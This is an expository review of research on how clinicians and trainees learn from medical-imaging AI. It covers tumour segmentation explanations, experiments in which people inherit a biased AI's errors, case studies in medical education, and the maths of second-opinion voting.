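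The drop in Dice score matters less for teaching, because a warning can flag a region for a trainee without deleting it. False alarms would still waste trainees' time and might persuade some to remove real tumour from the segmentation.

Ma and colleagues also tested their method on 96 brain tumour scans, where it again did better than the output-based methods. Some of the patterns they found matched swelling, dead tissue in the tumour's core and the tumour's margin. This is promising because a display could in principle show a trainee that the outlined area activates the swelling pattern, which would be much closer to a teacher's explanation than a yellow patch is. But some of the patterns that best predict failure have no meaning that people can recognise, so a display limited to the named ones could leave out much of what triggered the warning. The team hasn't tested whether the warnings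 help clinicians find errors or learn from them.

### Which scans the outline depends on

Radiologists find tumours by comparing different kinds of MRI scan, known as contrasts. Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Here Comes the Explanation*, measured how much a model relies on each contrast. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who contributed to it.

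Suppose a model can use two contrasts. It scores a Dice of 0 with neither, 0.5 with contrast A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.7 with both. Adding A improves the score by 0.5 when the model has nothing else and by 0.4 when it already has B, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.45. B's is 0.25, and the two values add up to 0.7, the score with both contrasts. Ren and colleagues did the same calculation using all combinations of four contrasts.

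One study measured how much each type of MRI scan contributed to the outlines drawn by four model designs, using data from 1,351 patients. The scan taken after the contrast agent and a water-sensitive scan called FLAIR generally contributed most, which makes medical sense. But the contributions differed significantly between designs, and between copies of the same design trained on different parts of the data. The four designs' average Dice scores were nevertheless all close to 0.78. Two models can therefore get similar scores while relying on the scans differently, and a trainee who treats either model's weighting as the correct method may be learning a quirk of how that model was built or trained.

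*Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (2025) compared a model's rankings of the four contrasts with human rankings. For about 100 patients, the two agreed more closely when the model's outline was better. Two medical students made one of the human rankings, and the other came from a published protocol. No radiologists ranked the scans, although the result is often described as agreement with clinicians. Outlines also tended to be worse when copies of a model, each trained on different data, ranked the contrasts differently.

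Shapley values of this kind wouldn't help much with the trainee's wide outline. They might show that the model relied on FLAIR, where swelling is bright, which is a useful hint. But they apply to the whole tumour, so they don't show which part of its edge is wrong. Calculating them also requires the Dice score, which depends on having a correct outline, and nobody has one for a new patient. They are better suited to a teaching collection of cases that already have correct outlines.

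### When experts disagree about the error

All these methods treat the reference standard as the truth, although experts often disagree about where a brain tumour ends.

Eight specialists at three US academic centres rated 60 outlines that a model had drawn on scans of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive glioma, after surgery or a biopsy. Four specialists rated each outline on a scale from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes). Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34. This measure is

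α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The specialists disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have by chance. For 20 of the 60 outlines, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two steps apart, as when one specialist rejects an outline that another would use after minor changes.

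Some specialists were stricter than others, but the specialists also ranked the outlines differently. They disagreed most about tumours with diffuse edges, uneven brightness or several separate parts. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, because most specialists who rated the same outline twice gave similar ratings.

The ratings also had little to do with the Dice score. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match by comparing every possible pair of cases:

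τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between the Dice score and the average rating it was 0.23. Ignoring ties, the outline with the higher Dice score also had the better rating in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure of the distance between the two outlines near where they differ most did better, at 0.51. Specialists may accept many small deviations along an edge but reject an outline that extends far into healthy tissue at one point, even if both errors involve the same number of pixels.

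These cases were difficult because scars and other effects of treatment can look like tumour after surgery, and the specialists saw only FLAIR scans. The outlines they judged covered the whole bright area, including the swelling that participants in the 2023 experiment had to leave out. An outline that includes swelling can be correct for one task and a serious error for another, so a trainee needs to know which task the reference was made for.

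A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has made a mistake worth learning from. In the same project, different experts' outlines agreed with each other less (average Dice score 0.64) than the model's outlines agreed with its reference (0.72).

Some errors are much less ambiguous. The specialists tended to agree when the tumour had a clear edge, or when the model had marked an area plainly separate from it. Teachers could collect outlines from several experts and count as errors only the parts of the model's outline that nearly all the experts reject.

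The specialists disagreed more about outlines where the model's uncertainty was high, so a yellow area may mean that the model is about to make a mistake, or that the scan doesn't show clearly where the edge is. If the model is wrong, the trainee should look for the medical reason and correct the outline. If experts remain divided, the yellow is correct, and the trainee should learn to be less certain about that edge.

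## People who repeat a system's errors after it is switched off

The tumour experiment couldn't show whether radiologists given bad AI support without explanations had picked up the AI's mistakes or were just confused. A test for bias inheritance needs an AI that is wrong in one known way, so that researchers can look for that mistake in the work people later do without it.

The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute ran such a test in experiments published in 2023. The participants were not clinicians, and the disease, the tissue and the AI were all invented, which limits what we can conclude about hospitals. The advantage is that almost every sample had an undisputed right answer, which real tumours often lack.

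### An AI with the wrong cut-off

Participants played a doctor checking tissue samples for "Lindsay Syndrome". Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, scattered at random. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones and negative if it had fewer. Half the participants got the opposite rule, but this description uses the first version throughout. The samples came in six mixes, from 80% dark and 20% light, written 80/20, to 20/80.

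Everyone first had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly. They then judged 60 samples, ten of each mix. Some worked alone, while others saw a coloured label reading "positive" or "negative" above each sample. They believed the labels came from an AI, but the researchers had fixed them in advance.

| Dark/light cells | Correct answer | AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20, 70/30, 60/40 | Positive | Positive |
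| 40/60 | Negative | Positive |
| 30/70, 20/80 | Negative | Negative |

The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which were the 40/60 samples. None of those ten appeared in the first ten trials, so participants saw the AI succeed before they saw it fail.

A system that looks at the right feature but uses the wrong cut-off would give this advice. A doctor would give the same answers by calling a sample positive whenever more than about 35% of its cells were dark, instead of more than 50%. The system in the trainee's case is similar because it finds the tumour but draws the edge too far out.

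### What people did with the AI on and off

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only over-reliance. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, while students working alone misjudged 0.69. (The paper's table of error rates gives slightly lower figures, 19% and 6%, without explanation.) Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other mixes.

The second experiment added 25 samples after the same 60, and everyone judged these without the AI. The 199 participants were paid volunteers recruited through Prolific. While the AI was on, its users misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people without it. After it was switched off, its former users still misjudged 18% of samples of this kind, compared with 5% for the others, and they made the same errors the AI had made.

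The unaided phase also included five samples with exactly equal numbers of dark and light cells. These had no right answer, and the AI had never given advice on anything like them. Someone without a bias would call about 2.5 of the five positive. Former users of the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 2.91 times on average, and the other group did so 2.15 times. The difference is statistically reliable, but almost half of it comes from the comparison group leaning the other way.

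In the third experiment, all 197 participants judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. A message told them when the AI was on and when it was off. The AI was wrong more often in this experiment, on ten of the 40 samples. People who started with it had an error rate of 0.37 on the 40/60 samples while it was on and 0.33 after it was switched off. They also gave the biased answer on an average of 3.72 of the five evenly mixed samples, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used the AI. Because 2.65 is close to chance, this is better evidence than the second experiment's that the bias spread to new cases.

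Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. Participants who began alone misjudged 7% of the 40/60 samples, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI began advising them. They had just shown they could do the task, yet they accepted advice that contradicted what was on the screen.

The second and third experiments meet two of the three conditions for a test of learning. Participants worked unaided, and the samples were new, because the random scatter of cells made each one different. But there was no delay, because the unaided phase began as soon as the assisted one ended. In later versions of the task, the whole session took about 13 minutes. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but it is unknown whether anyone would still show the bias the next day.

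The same researchers have replicated the basic result. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) again compared people who used a biased AI with people who had no assistance, then had both groups classify new samples alone. Those who had used the AI still made more errors on the kind of case it had got wrong. They call such a system a poor mentor.

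### Why noticing mistakes didn't prevent copying

In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. One would expect people who notice an adviser's mistakes to stop repeating them.

Part of the answer may be that the people who noticed and the people who copied were not all the same people. The paper doesn't report error rates separately for those who noticed mistakes, but one can work out an extreme case. Suppose 19.3% of the people who used the AI first noticed nothing, the same share as in the experiment as a whole, and that every one of them went on to misjudge every 40/60 sample alone. They would account for 0.193 of the average error rate of 0.33. The rest would have to come from the people who did notice:

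(0.33 − 0.193) / 0.807 = 0.17

Even if everyone who noticed no mistakes had copied every error, people who had noticed mistakes would have misjudged 17% of these samples, more than twice the 7% for people who had never used the AI. The real figure is probably higher, since that assumption is unlikely to be true. So noticing mistakes may have helped people avoid repeating them, but it can't have been enough.

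A more important reason is that people can know an AI makes mistakes without knowing which mistakes it makes. In the first experiment of a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to estimate how much of the AI's advice had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. People who had received no information about the AI's accuracy guessed 22.3% on average, closer than either group that had, but they also accepted its wrong advice most often.

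To avoid copying the bias, participants had to notice that all the errors fell on one mix and went in one direction. This was hard because the wrong labels came one at a time among many correct ones and looked exactly like them. Vicente and Matute mention feedback only for the practice trials, so a participant who suspected a mistake apparently had no way to confirm it.

People also may not have examined each sample closely enough to become suspicious. Vicente and Matute suggest that the bright labels drew more attention than the cells, and that participants settled on a general rule about whether to follow the AI instead of judging each piece of advice. Errors increased during the assisted phase in both experiments that tracked them, which fits this explanation. In the second experiment, the AI was right 83% of the time, so mostly following it would have seemed sensible. Few participants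 can have realised that they were much better at the task than the AI, since people working alone on the same samples were right about 99% of the time.

In the first two experiments, participants who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and more accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. Trust may have led them to copy, but copying may also have raised their trust, because the researchers asked about trust after the task, and someone who had accepted most of the advice would have had fewer chances to find fault with it. In the third experiment, the correlations were only about 0.05.

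The labels also came with no indication of uncertainty. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd, who was not involved in the research, says that people signal uncertainty with pauses, gestures or an "um", while algorithms deliver right and wrong answers with the same apparent confidence. A confidence display is meant to show that uncertainty. If the AI had shown low confidence on the 40/60 samples, participants might have worked out where it made errors, not just that it made some. None of the 2023 or 2026 experiments included such a display, so this is a guess.

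### A lapse of attention or a new rule

Vicente and Matute give two possible explanations for the errors people made after the AI was off. Participants may have stopped examining the cells while the labels were there and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's advice. The difference matters for training because a lapse of attention should pass after a few cases, but a trainee who has learned a wrong rule will keep using it until someone corrects it.

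The second experiment gives some support to the attention explanation, because the error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.18 when the AI went off. But this drop would also occur if some participants had accepted labels they didn't believe and stopped once there were no labels to accept. A better test is whether the remaining errors fade as people continue alone. The third experiment had enough samples to check this, and errors did not reliably decrease between the first five 40/60 samples that people judged alone and the last five. Vicente and Matute count both this result and the spread of the bias to the evenly mixed samples in favour of learning.

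They also point out that errors in the third experiment did not fall significantly at the moment the AI was switched off. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the drop (t = 2.86) would easily have been significant as a single comparison and missed the threshold only after a correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the errors probably did disappear at once.

The error rates for the other mixes are the strongest evidence that people learned something, although Vicente and Matute don't use them to decide between the two explanations. A 60/40 sample should be about as difficult as a 40/60 sample, since each is ten percentage points from an even mix. Someone who wasn't paying attention should misjudge both. In the third experiment, former users of the AI misjudged 33% of the 40/60 samples and 1% of the 60/40 samples. Inattention alone doesn't explain why they misjudged one mix so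 much more often than the other.

A shifted cut-off would explain these results. If participants had come to accept fewer dark cells as enough for a positive result, they should have called most evenly mixed samples positive, and they did so about 74% of the time. They should also have made occasional errors on 30/70 samples, even though the AI had judged those correctly. Their error rate on these samples was 5%, compared with almost zero for people who had never used the AI. This difference is small and the paper reports no test of it, but it is in the expected direction.

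Participants may instead have learned only to answer "positive" whenever they were unsure. Half of the 60 samples in the second experiment were positive, but the AI called 40 of them positive, so its users could have concluded that the disease was common. This would produce the same one-sided errors without any change in how they understood a 40/60 sample. In the tumour example, one trainee might now believe that the bright rim is tumour, while another has just got into the habit of drawing large outlines. A teacher would correct these two problems differently, but the experiments can't distinguish between them.

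### Whether a warning helps

If people copy errors partly because they trust the system too much, the simplest remedy is to warn them. The 2026 follow-up tested this with the same task in three experiments, each with 60 assisted samples followed by 25 unaided ones. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong, which was the 40/60 mix in the first experiment and the 60/40 mix in the other two.

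| Experiment | Information about the AI | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of advice is wrong | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 80% of advice is correct | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | None | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2 | General warning | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | No warning | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | General warning | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 3 | No warning | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 0.04 | 0.06 |

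(The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equally large subgroups, one with an AI that missed the disease and one with an AI that found it in healthy tissue.)

#### Framing the AI's accuracy

In the first experiment, 175 university students read either that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, that 80% was correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but psychologists have known for decades that people respond differently to equivalent descriptions. In one older study that Vicente and Matute cite, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than a 50% failure rate.

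The group averages were in the order the researchers predicted, both with the AI and without it, but only one difference was statistically reliable. In the second half of the assisted phase, students who had read about the 20% error rate made fewer errors than students who had read nothing. The groups didn't differ reliably once the AI was off, and the two framings never differed reliably from each other.

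Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that emphasising the risk of error, more than accuracy, made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias, because the 20% message produced a significant improvement over no information and the 80% message didn't. This doesn't show that one message works better than the other, since the two results may have fallen on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance. The researchers also corrected for many comparisons, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in the unaided phase, where the error rate was 0.07 in one group and 0.19 in another. A hospital could quote a system's error rate instead of its accuracy at no cost, but this experiment is only weak evidence that clinicians would then learn less of the system's bias.

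Earlier research on framing is also mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found that people used an automated aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song found that people accepted an AI's recommendations less often when given any information about its performance, and that the framing made no difference. Mentioning the system's accuracy may be what helps, however it is framed.

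#### A general warning

The second experiment used a warning with no numbers. All 198 participants read that AI systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and give wrong recommendations.

This is the best evidence for warnings. People who received the warning made about half as many errors as people who didn't, both with the AI and after it was switched off. The overall difference between the groups was reliable, and there was no sign that it depended on whether the AI was on. Among people who weren't warned, the error rate only fell from 0.30 to 0.28 when the AI was switched off, which also supports the view that they had learned a rule.

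On the evenly mixed samples, people who had read the warning gave the biased answer 59% of the time and the others 66%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The first experiment found no reliable difference between its groups on these samples either. This is a serious limitation, because doctors most need independent judgement when the evidence is balanced.

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People accepted the wrong advice on 32% of the samples if they had read the warning and on 35% if they hadn't. People without the AI misjudged only 4% of the samples, so those who had it did far worse even when warned that it could be wrong.

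After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 0.15 for people who had been given a warning, 0.24 for people who hadn't, and 0.06 for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced bias inheritance, because only the group without a warning made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI. This has the same problem as the argument about framing, because the relevant comparison is between people with and without a warning, and that difference was not significant. The group with a warning also made two and a half times as many errors as people who had never used the AI, a difference that would have passed the usual threshold for significance if it had been the only comparison.

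If the warning worked in the third experiment, it reduced how much of the AI's bias people kept but, oddly, barely changed how often they followed the AI. Perhaps those who had read the warning went along with the labels without adopting them as a standard, as a junior doctor might carry out a consultant's instructions while privately disagreeing. If so, hospitals could protect clinicians' judgement even when they can't stop over-reliance. But in the second experiment the warning reduced both the errors people made while following the AI and those they repeated afterwards, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the difference seen in the third.

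Together, the two experiments suggest that a general warning probably reduces copying somewhat, by an amount that varies a lot between tests. The inherited errors also recur across experiments. In every experiment from 2023 and 2026 with an unaided phase, people who had used the AI without any warning misjudged between 18% and 33% of the relevant samples once they were working without it. In the experiments that had a comparison group without the AI, that group misjudged between 5% and 7%.

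#### What a warning leaves out

The researchers also looked at whether people resist some kinds of bad advice more than others. In the first experiment, participants copied more errors when the AI wrongly found the disease than when it wrongly ruled it out. Perhaps they thought a false alarm would do less harm than a missed illness. The next two experiments tested this and found no reliable effect. Volunteers judging an imaginary disease had little reason to weigh these errors differently, but clinicians do, so they might respond differently.

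Warnings can also do harm when they don't match the system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people trust a model less even though the model was fair. In the first 2026 experiment, information about the AI's accuracy did no such harm. When the advice was right, all three groups did about equally well. But the task was so easy that participants could have ignored the AI completely and done almost as well, whereas a clinician who ignores a good system on difficult scans could do much worse.

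A warning's main weakness is that it applies equally to every case. People who know that perhaps one label in five is wrong, but not which ones, have to examine every label with the same care, and most won't keep that up for long. An accurate local explanation could direct their attention to particular cases or areas. Vicente and Matute's participants received no explanations, so their experiments show how people behave with a biased system without them, the baseline that explanations would have to improve on.

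### How much this says about clinicians

The participants were students or paid online volunteers, and no patient depended on their answers. In the last experiment, the volunteers earned £1.30 for about 13 minutes. Some participants may have followed the labels because that was the quickest way to finish. A radiologist has more reason not to do this, because they have to sign the report. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, told Scientific American that the 2023 study has very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use, although he thought its design was "almost flawless" as psychology. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute agreed that the implications were limited and said that the premise was "not consistent with medical imaging".

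Vicente and Matute chose an easy task so that people could see the errors and so that nobody's expertise would affect the result. If people copy mistakes that they could avoid just by looking, they might copy even more when the right answer is hard to see. A trainee who can't tell tumour from swelling is less able than these volunteers were to notice when a system has confidently marked the wrong area in red.

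The volunteers, however, knew of no biological reason for their rule that a majority of dark cells meant disease, so an AI that seemed to use a slightly different cut-off didn't contradict anything they knew. Some may even have concluded that the AI was using information the instructions had left out. A radiologist knows why swelling looks bright, and an outline that includes it conflicts with that knowledge. This could make radiologists harder to mislead than the volunteers, but it would help a first-year trainee less than a specialist.

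### A nurse practitioner who learned to predict a model

The nearest clinical evidence is *When the model trains you*, a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues. It comes from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and involves children with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine can't drain properly. Some have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually start with an ultrasound and may then order a nuclear scan, which is more invasive.

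SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who runs the hospital's hydronephrosis clinic. She also oversees an AI model that researchers at the hospital developed to estimate from ultrasound images whether a child has an obstruction. She gradually found that she could predict its classifications. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The clinic sees up to 100 children a month, so the change could mean about 20 fewer scans in a busy month.

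The model wasn't supposed to affect anyone's decisions yet. It was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on real patients without using its output in their care. *The silent trial* explains that in the first such trial, from August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions, and the clinical team was not supposed to see them. If the blinding worked, Rickard must have learned about the model in some other part of the project.

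Kwong's team calls the change "induced belief revision" and describes two ways it can happen. Clinicians may develop an intuition while collecting and labelling the data for a model, or from repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs. SickKids attributes Rickard's change to repeated exposure to the model. But someone who spends months labelling ultrasounds is also studying them, and might improve even if the finished model were useless.

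Explanations may also have contributed. The model uses Grad-CAM to produce heat maps of the areas of an ultrasound that mattered most to its prediction. If Rickard saw these, they could have shown her which features to look at. The hospital's account doesn't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the predictions.

This evidence comes from a single clinician, with no comparison group. (The 2026 paper by Vicente and Matute describes a change in a group of clinicians, but the hospital's account mentions only Rickard.) Rickard saw many patients during those three years and would probably have become more selective about scans anyway. SickKids says she made no other changes to her practice, but ordinary experience could still explain the change. SickKids also treats the fall in scans as an improvement without saying whether any child with an obstruction went undiagnosed for longer as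 a result. Without that information, we can't tell whether her judgement improved or she simply became more willing to skip the test.

The case suggests that a clinician can unintentionally absorb a model's way of judging cases over years of normal work. Vicente and Matute's experiments show that people can absorb a wrong way of judging just as easily. Neither the case nor the experiments show a clinician inheriting a real model's bias, but together they make it plausible.

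What a clinician learns from a model also depends on the model's training data. The SickKids model counted a child as having an obstruction if the child eventually had surgery to relieve it, so its standard was the past decisions of the hospital's surgeons. If those surgeons had operated too readily on some kinds of patient, the model could have learned the same tendency and passed it on to clinicians who learned from its predictions.

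The case also poses a practical problem for silent trials, which researchers run partly to compare a model with ordinary care. If clinicians learn from the model during the trial, their care is no longer ordinary, and the model will seem to add less than it does. Rickard's team recommends minimizing clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially in clinics where one person provides most of the care.

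## Medical novices who learned lung cancer diagnosis with AI

Mandy Rickard, the SickKids nurse practitioner, learned to predict a model's output although nobody had set out to teach her with it. A medical school could deliberately teach students with AI by having them study scans alongside its assessments. Researchers tested this approach in a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students. They varied whether the students had AI during training, during practice (when they diagnosed cases after training), or during both.

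Training with AI and having it during practice each improved students' diagnoses, and students who had it at both stages were the most accurate.

The students who had AI only during training matter most for the question of learning, because they diagnosed the later cases unaided. Unlike the brain tumour experiment, this one also had a comparison group that never used AI.

But an average gain can hide copied errors. Suppose students start out right about 60% of scans of every kind, and the AI makes all its mistakes on one type of tumour that appears in a tenth of scans. After training with the AI, the students are right about 75% of the other scans but only 40% of the scans with this tumour. Their overall accuracy is now

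0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 40% = 71.5%

The students could have gained 11.5 points overall and still lost 20 points on the cases where the AI was wrong. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the AI was wrong, on which scans, and how the students later judged similar scans. We can't determine any of this from the accuracy gains, or how long those gains lasted.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Vicente's team that had a similar mixture of results. Medical trainees kept making a biased AI's errors when they later worked alone, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case it had judged correctly.

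Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also warn that people can become more accurate without getting any better at telling cases apart. Suppose a test has 60 scans with cancer and 40 without, and a student catches 36 of the cancers and clears 32 of the healthy scans, for 68 correct answers. After training, the student calls "cancer" more readily, catching 48 cancers but clearing only 24 healthy scans. The total rises to 72, but the student has only swapped missed cancers for false alarms. On a test with 40 cancers and 60 healthy scans, the same change would have lowered the score from 72 to 68. Researchers can detect this by reporting sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers catch) separately from specificity (the share of healthy scans that they clear).

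### Learning a rule that nobody states

Students can learn from an AI that gives no reasons by working out a rule from its answers. Suppose a student sees a lung scan with a small, ragged spot and an estimate that it is 85% likely to be cancer. The next scan has a smooth, round spot and an estimate of 10%. After many such scans, the student finds ragged spots more suspicious without having been told that edges matter.

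A probability estimate can teach novices more than a plain "cancer" or "no cancer". A scan marked 95% is probably a typical example, while one marked 55% may show what a borderline case looks like. This only works if the estimates are well calibrated, because an overconfident system would make borderline cases look typical.

Psychologists call this kind of improvement perceptual learning. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* describes people learning to extract the important features of an image even when those features are hard to put into words. According to *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, Posner and Keele showed more than 50 years ago that people could sort examples of a visual category without explicit knowledge of it. Similarly, we can usually tell whether a face is male or female, but few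 of us could list the distances and contrasts we rely on.

In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices over four sessions to decide which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour and to point to it. One group saw 30 sets of normal and abnormal images six times each, and another saw 60 sets three times each, for 180 presentations in both groups. The novices improved during training and also did better on X-rays they had never seen. The two groups did about equally well on the new X-rays, so within this range, more variety was no better than more repetition.

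Radiology residents mostly learn differently. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* describes their training as based on rules, with little effort to group many examples of the same problem or to tell residents immediately whether they were right. Some teaching software already takes the perceptual approach. The modules covered in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* don't rely on explicit instruction, and they adjust to each trainee's performance.

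An AI could label thousands of scans that no expert has time to label, but some of its labels will be wrong. The harm this does depends on whether the errors share a pattern. If the AI is wrong about ten scans in 100 and these have nothing in common, the student will probably still learn roughly the right rule. If all ten show small, smooth cancers that the AI labels harmless, the examples consistently teach the student that small, smooth spots are safe. Vicente and Matute's participants learned from an AI whose errors shared a pattern.

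Students therefore don't need explanations to learn from AI. In the brain tumour experiment, radiologists with good, unexplained support also improved their outlines. But in both cases the advice was helpful on the whole. Explanations could still make learning faster, as they seemed to do for the radiologists, and they may matter most when the advice is wrong. A student who has absorbed a rule from examples may be unable to state it, which makes it hard for the student or a teacher to notice that part of it is false. A teacher can more easily correct a student who can state the rule, such as "small, smooth spots are harmless".

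Feedback may partly substitute for explanations. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and Vicente in which people learned to diagnose with different kinds of AI support. Participants later judged cases alone, and some of these cases followed a diagnostic criterion that was hidden from them. Accuracy on those cases depended on the kind of support participants had received, particularly on whether it had included feedback after each case. Cabitza and Vicente think participants had acquired transferable knowledge. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reply that participants may only have become more or less inclined to give one answer, as in the example of the student who answers "cancer" more often.

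### When examples fail to teach

Other attempts to train medical students with AI have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, compares two of them. Cheng and colleagues found that students who trained with AI got better at finding hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. Dao and colleagues found no significant difference between students who learned to read chest X-rays with AI and a control group. Cheng's students had 100 training cases and one yes-or-no question. Dao's students had only 15 cases, and their AI was less accurate because it had to detect several problems at once. If students learn by working out a rule from examples, we would expect few cases and unreliable answers to teach them little.

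The same review cites a study by Rudie and colleagues as a sign of AI's educational potential. Trainees reading brain MRI scans reached the correct diagnosis 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. But the higher score was measured while trainees were using the AI, so it doesn't show that they learned from it.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a more favourable trial, in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. But with only 12 residents in three groups, one or two unusually able people could account for much of the advantage over studying alone.

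The dental trial had far more participants and a proper unaided test, and its AI group didn't improve. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, 79 students completed tests before and after training, each with 60 tooth surfaces to judge. The average score went from 30.0 to 27.7 for students who trained with AI and from 28.8 to 27.4 for those who trained without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, so neither kind of training seems to have taught the students much.

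One likely reason is that the AI's marks on the 20 training X-rays didn't show how deep the decay went. Students had to grade depth on a six-step scale from a sound tooth to deep decay, but the software only highlighted areas of suspected decay. Students could have learned from these marks where decay tends to appear, but the test didn't measure that. A teacher led both sessions, but an hour may have been too short to make up for the missing information.

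The paper credits AI with making the students more efficient, but the evidence for this is weak. The average grading error rose in both groups, by 0.09 steps with AI and 0.12 without. Only the increase in the group without AI was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.03 steps would hardly matter even if it were real. The AI group finished the final test three minutes sooner, but it had already been 2.6 minutes faster before training, and both groups sped up by about four minutes.

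The dental students did no worse with AI than without it, which is mildly reassuring. But we can't tell from the trial whether they would have copied a systematic error, because they apparently learned little from the AI.

### Why a second opinion needs different mistakes

So far we have looked at one reader at a time, but hospitals often ask more than one doctor about a difficult scan. The benefit depends on whether the doctors make different mistakes.

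Suppose three readers each misjudge 20% of scans and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them happen to be wrong about the same scan:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of scans, about half as often as one reader. If all three readers always err on the same scans, the majority is wrong on 20%, so the two extra doctors don't reduce errors.

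Many second-opinion systems use this rule, though they aren't described as votes. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* models one for skin biopsies, in which two doctors judge a sample independently and, if they disagree, a third decides. With only two possible answers, the result always matches a majority vote among the three.

Combining independent judgements works with real doctors. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, applied a majority rule and two related rules to mammogram readings. With each rule, groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports similar gains for images of the lower spine, but a group beat its best member only when its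 members were about equally good. If one reader is wrong on 5% of scans and the other two on 20%, the majority is wrong on 5.6%, slightly worse than the best reader alone.

Real readers' errors are never fully independent, because some scans are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader is still wrong on 20% of scans overall, but a tenth of scans mislead all three and their other errors are independent. The majority is now wrong on 13.1% of scans.

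Readers also influence each other. UK breast screening uses two readers, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the first was more experienced than the second. This didn't measurably harm the service, but any AI that makes readers more alike adds to the existing overlap in their judgments.

### Shared errors from AI in practice and in training

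An AI used during practice gives every reader the same advice about the same scan, so wrong advice pushes them all towards the same mistake.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, and each reader accepts its wrong answer on 60% of those. Correct advice helps on the other scans, where each reader is wrong only 5% of the time. The table compares these readers with readers who have no AI.

| Readers | Error of one reader | Error of the majority |
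|---|---|---|
| No AI, independent errors | 20% | 10.4% |
| No AI, a tenth of scans mislead everyone | 20% | 13.1% |
| AI on during practice | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Equally accurate readers with independent errors | 10.5% | 3.1% |

In this example, the AI nearly halves each reader's errors and also makes the majority vote more accurate. But the majority is still wrong more than twice as often as it would be if equally good readers made independent errors. On the scans the AI gets wrong, each reader is wrong about 60% of the time and the majority about 65%, because voting makes whichever answer most readers favour more likely to be chosen.

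With a less helpful AI, the committee could make more errors than before. If the AI lowered each reader's error rate from 20% to 15% but made all three err on the same scans, the majority's error rate would rise from 10.4% to 15%. A hospital that tested its doctors individually would see their improvement but miss the rise in the committee's error rate.

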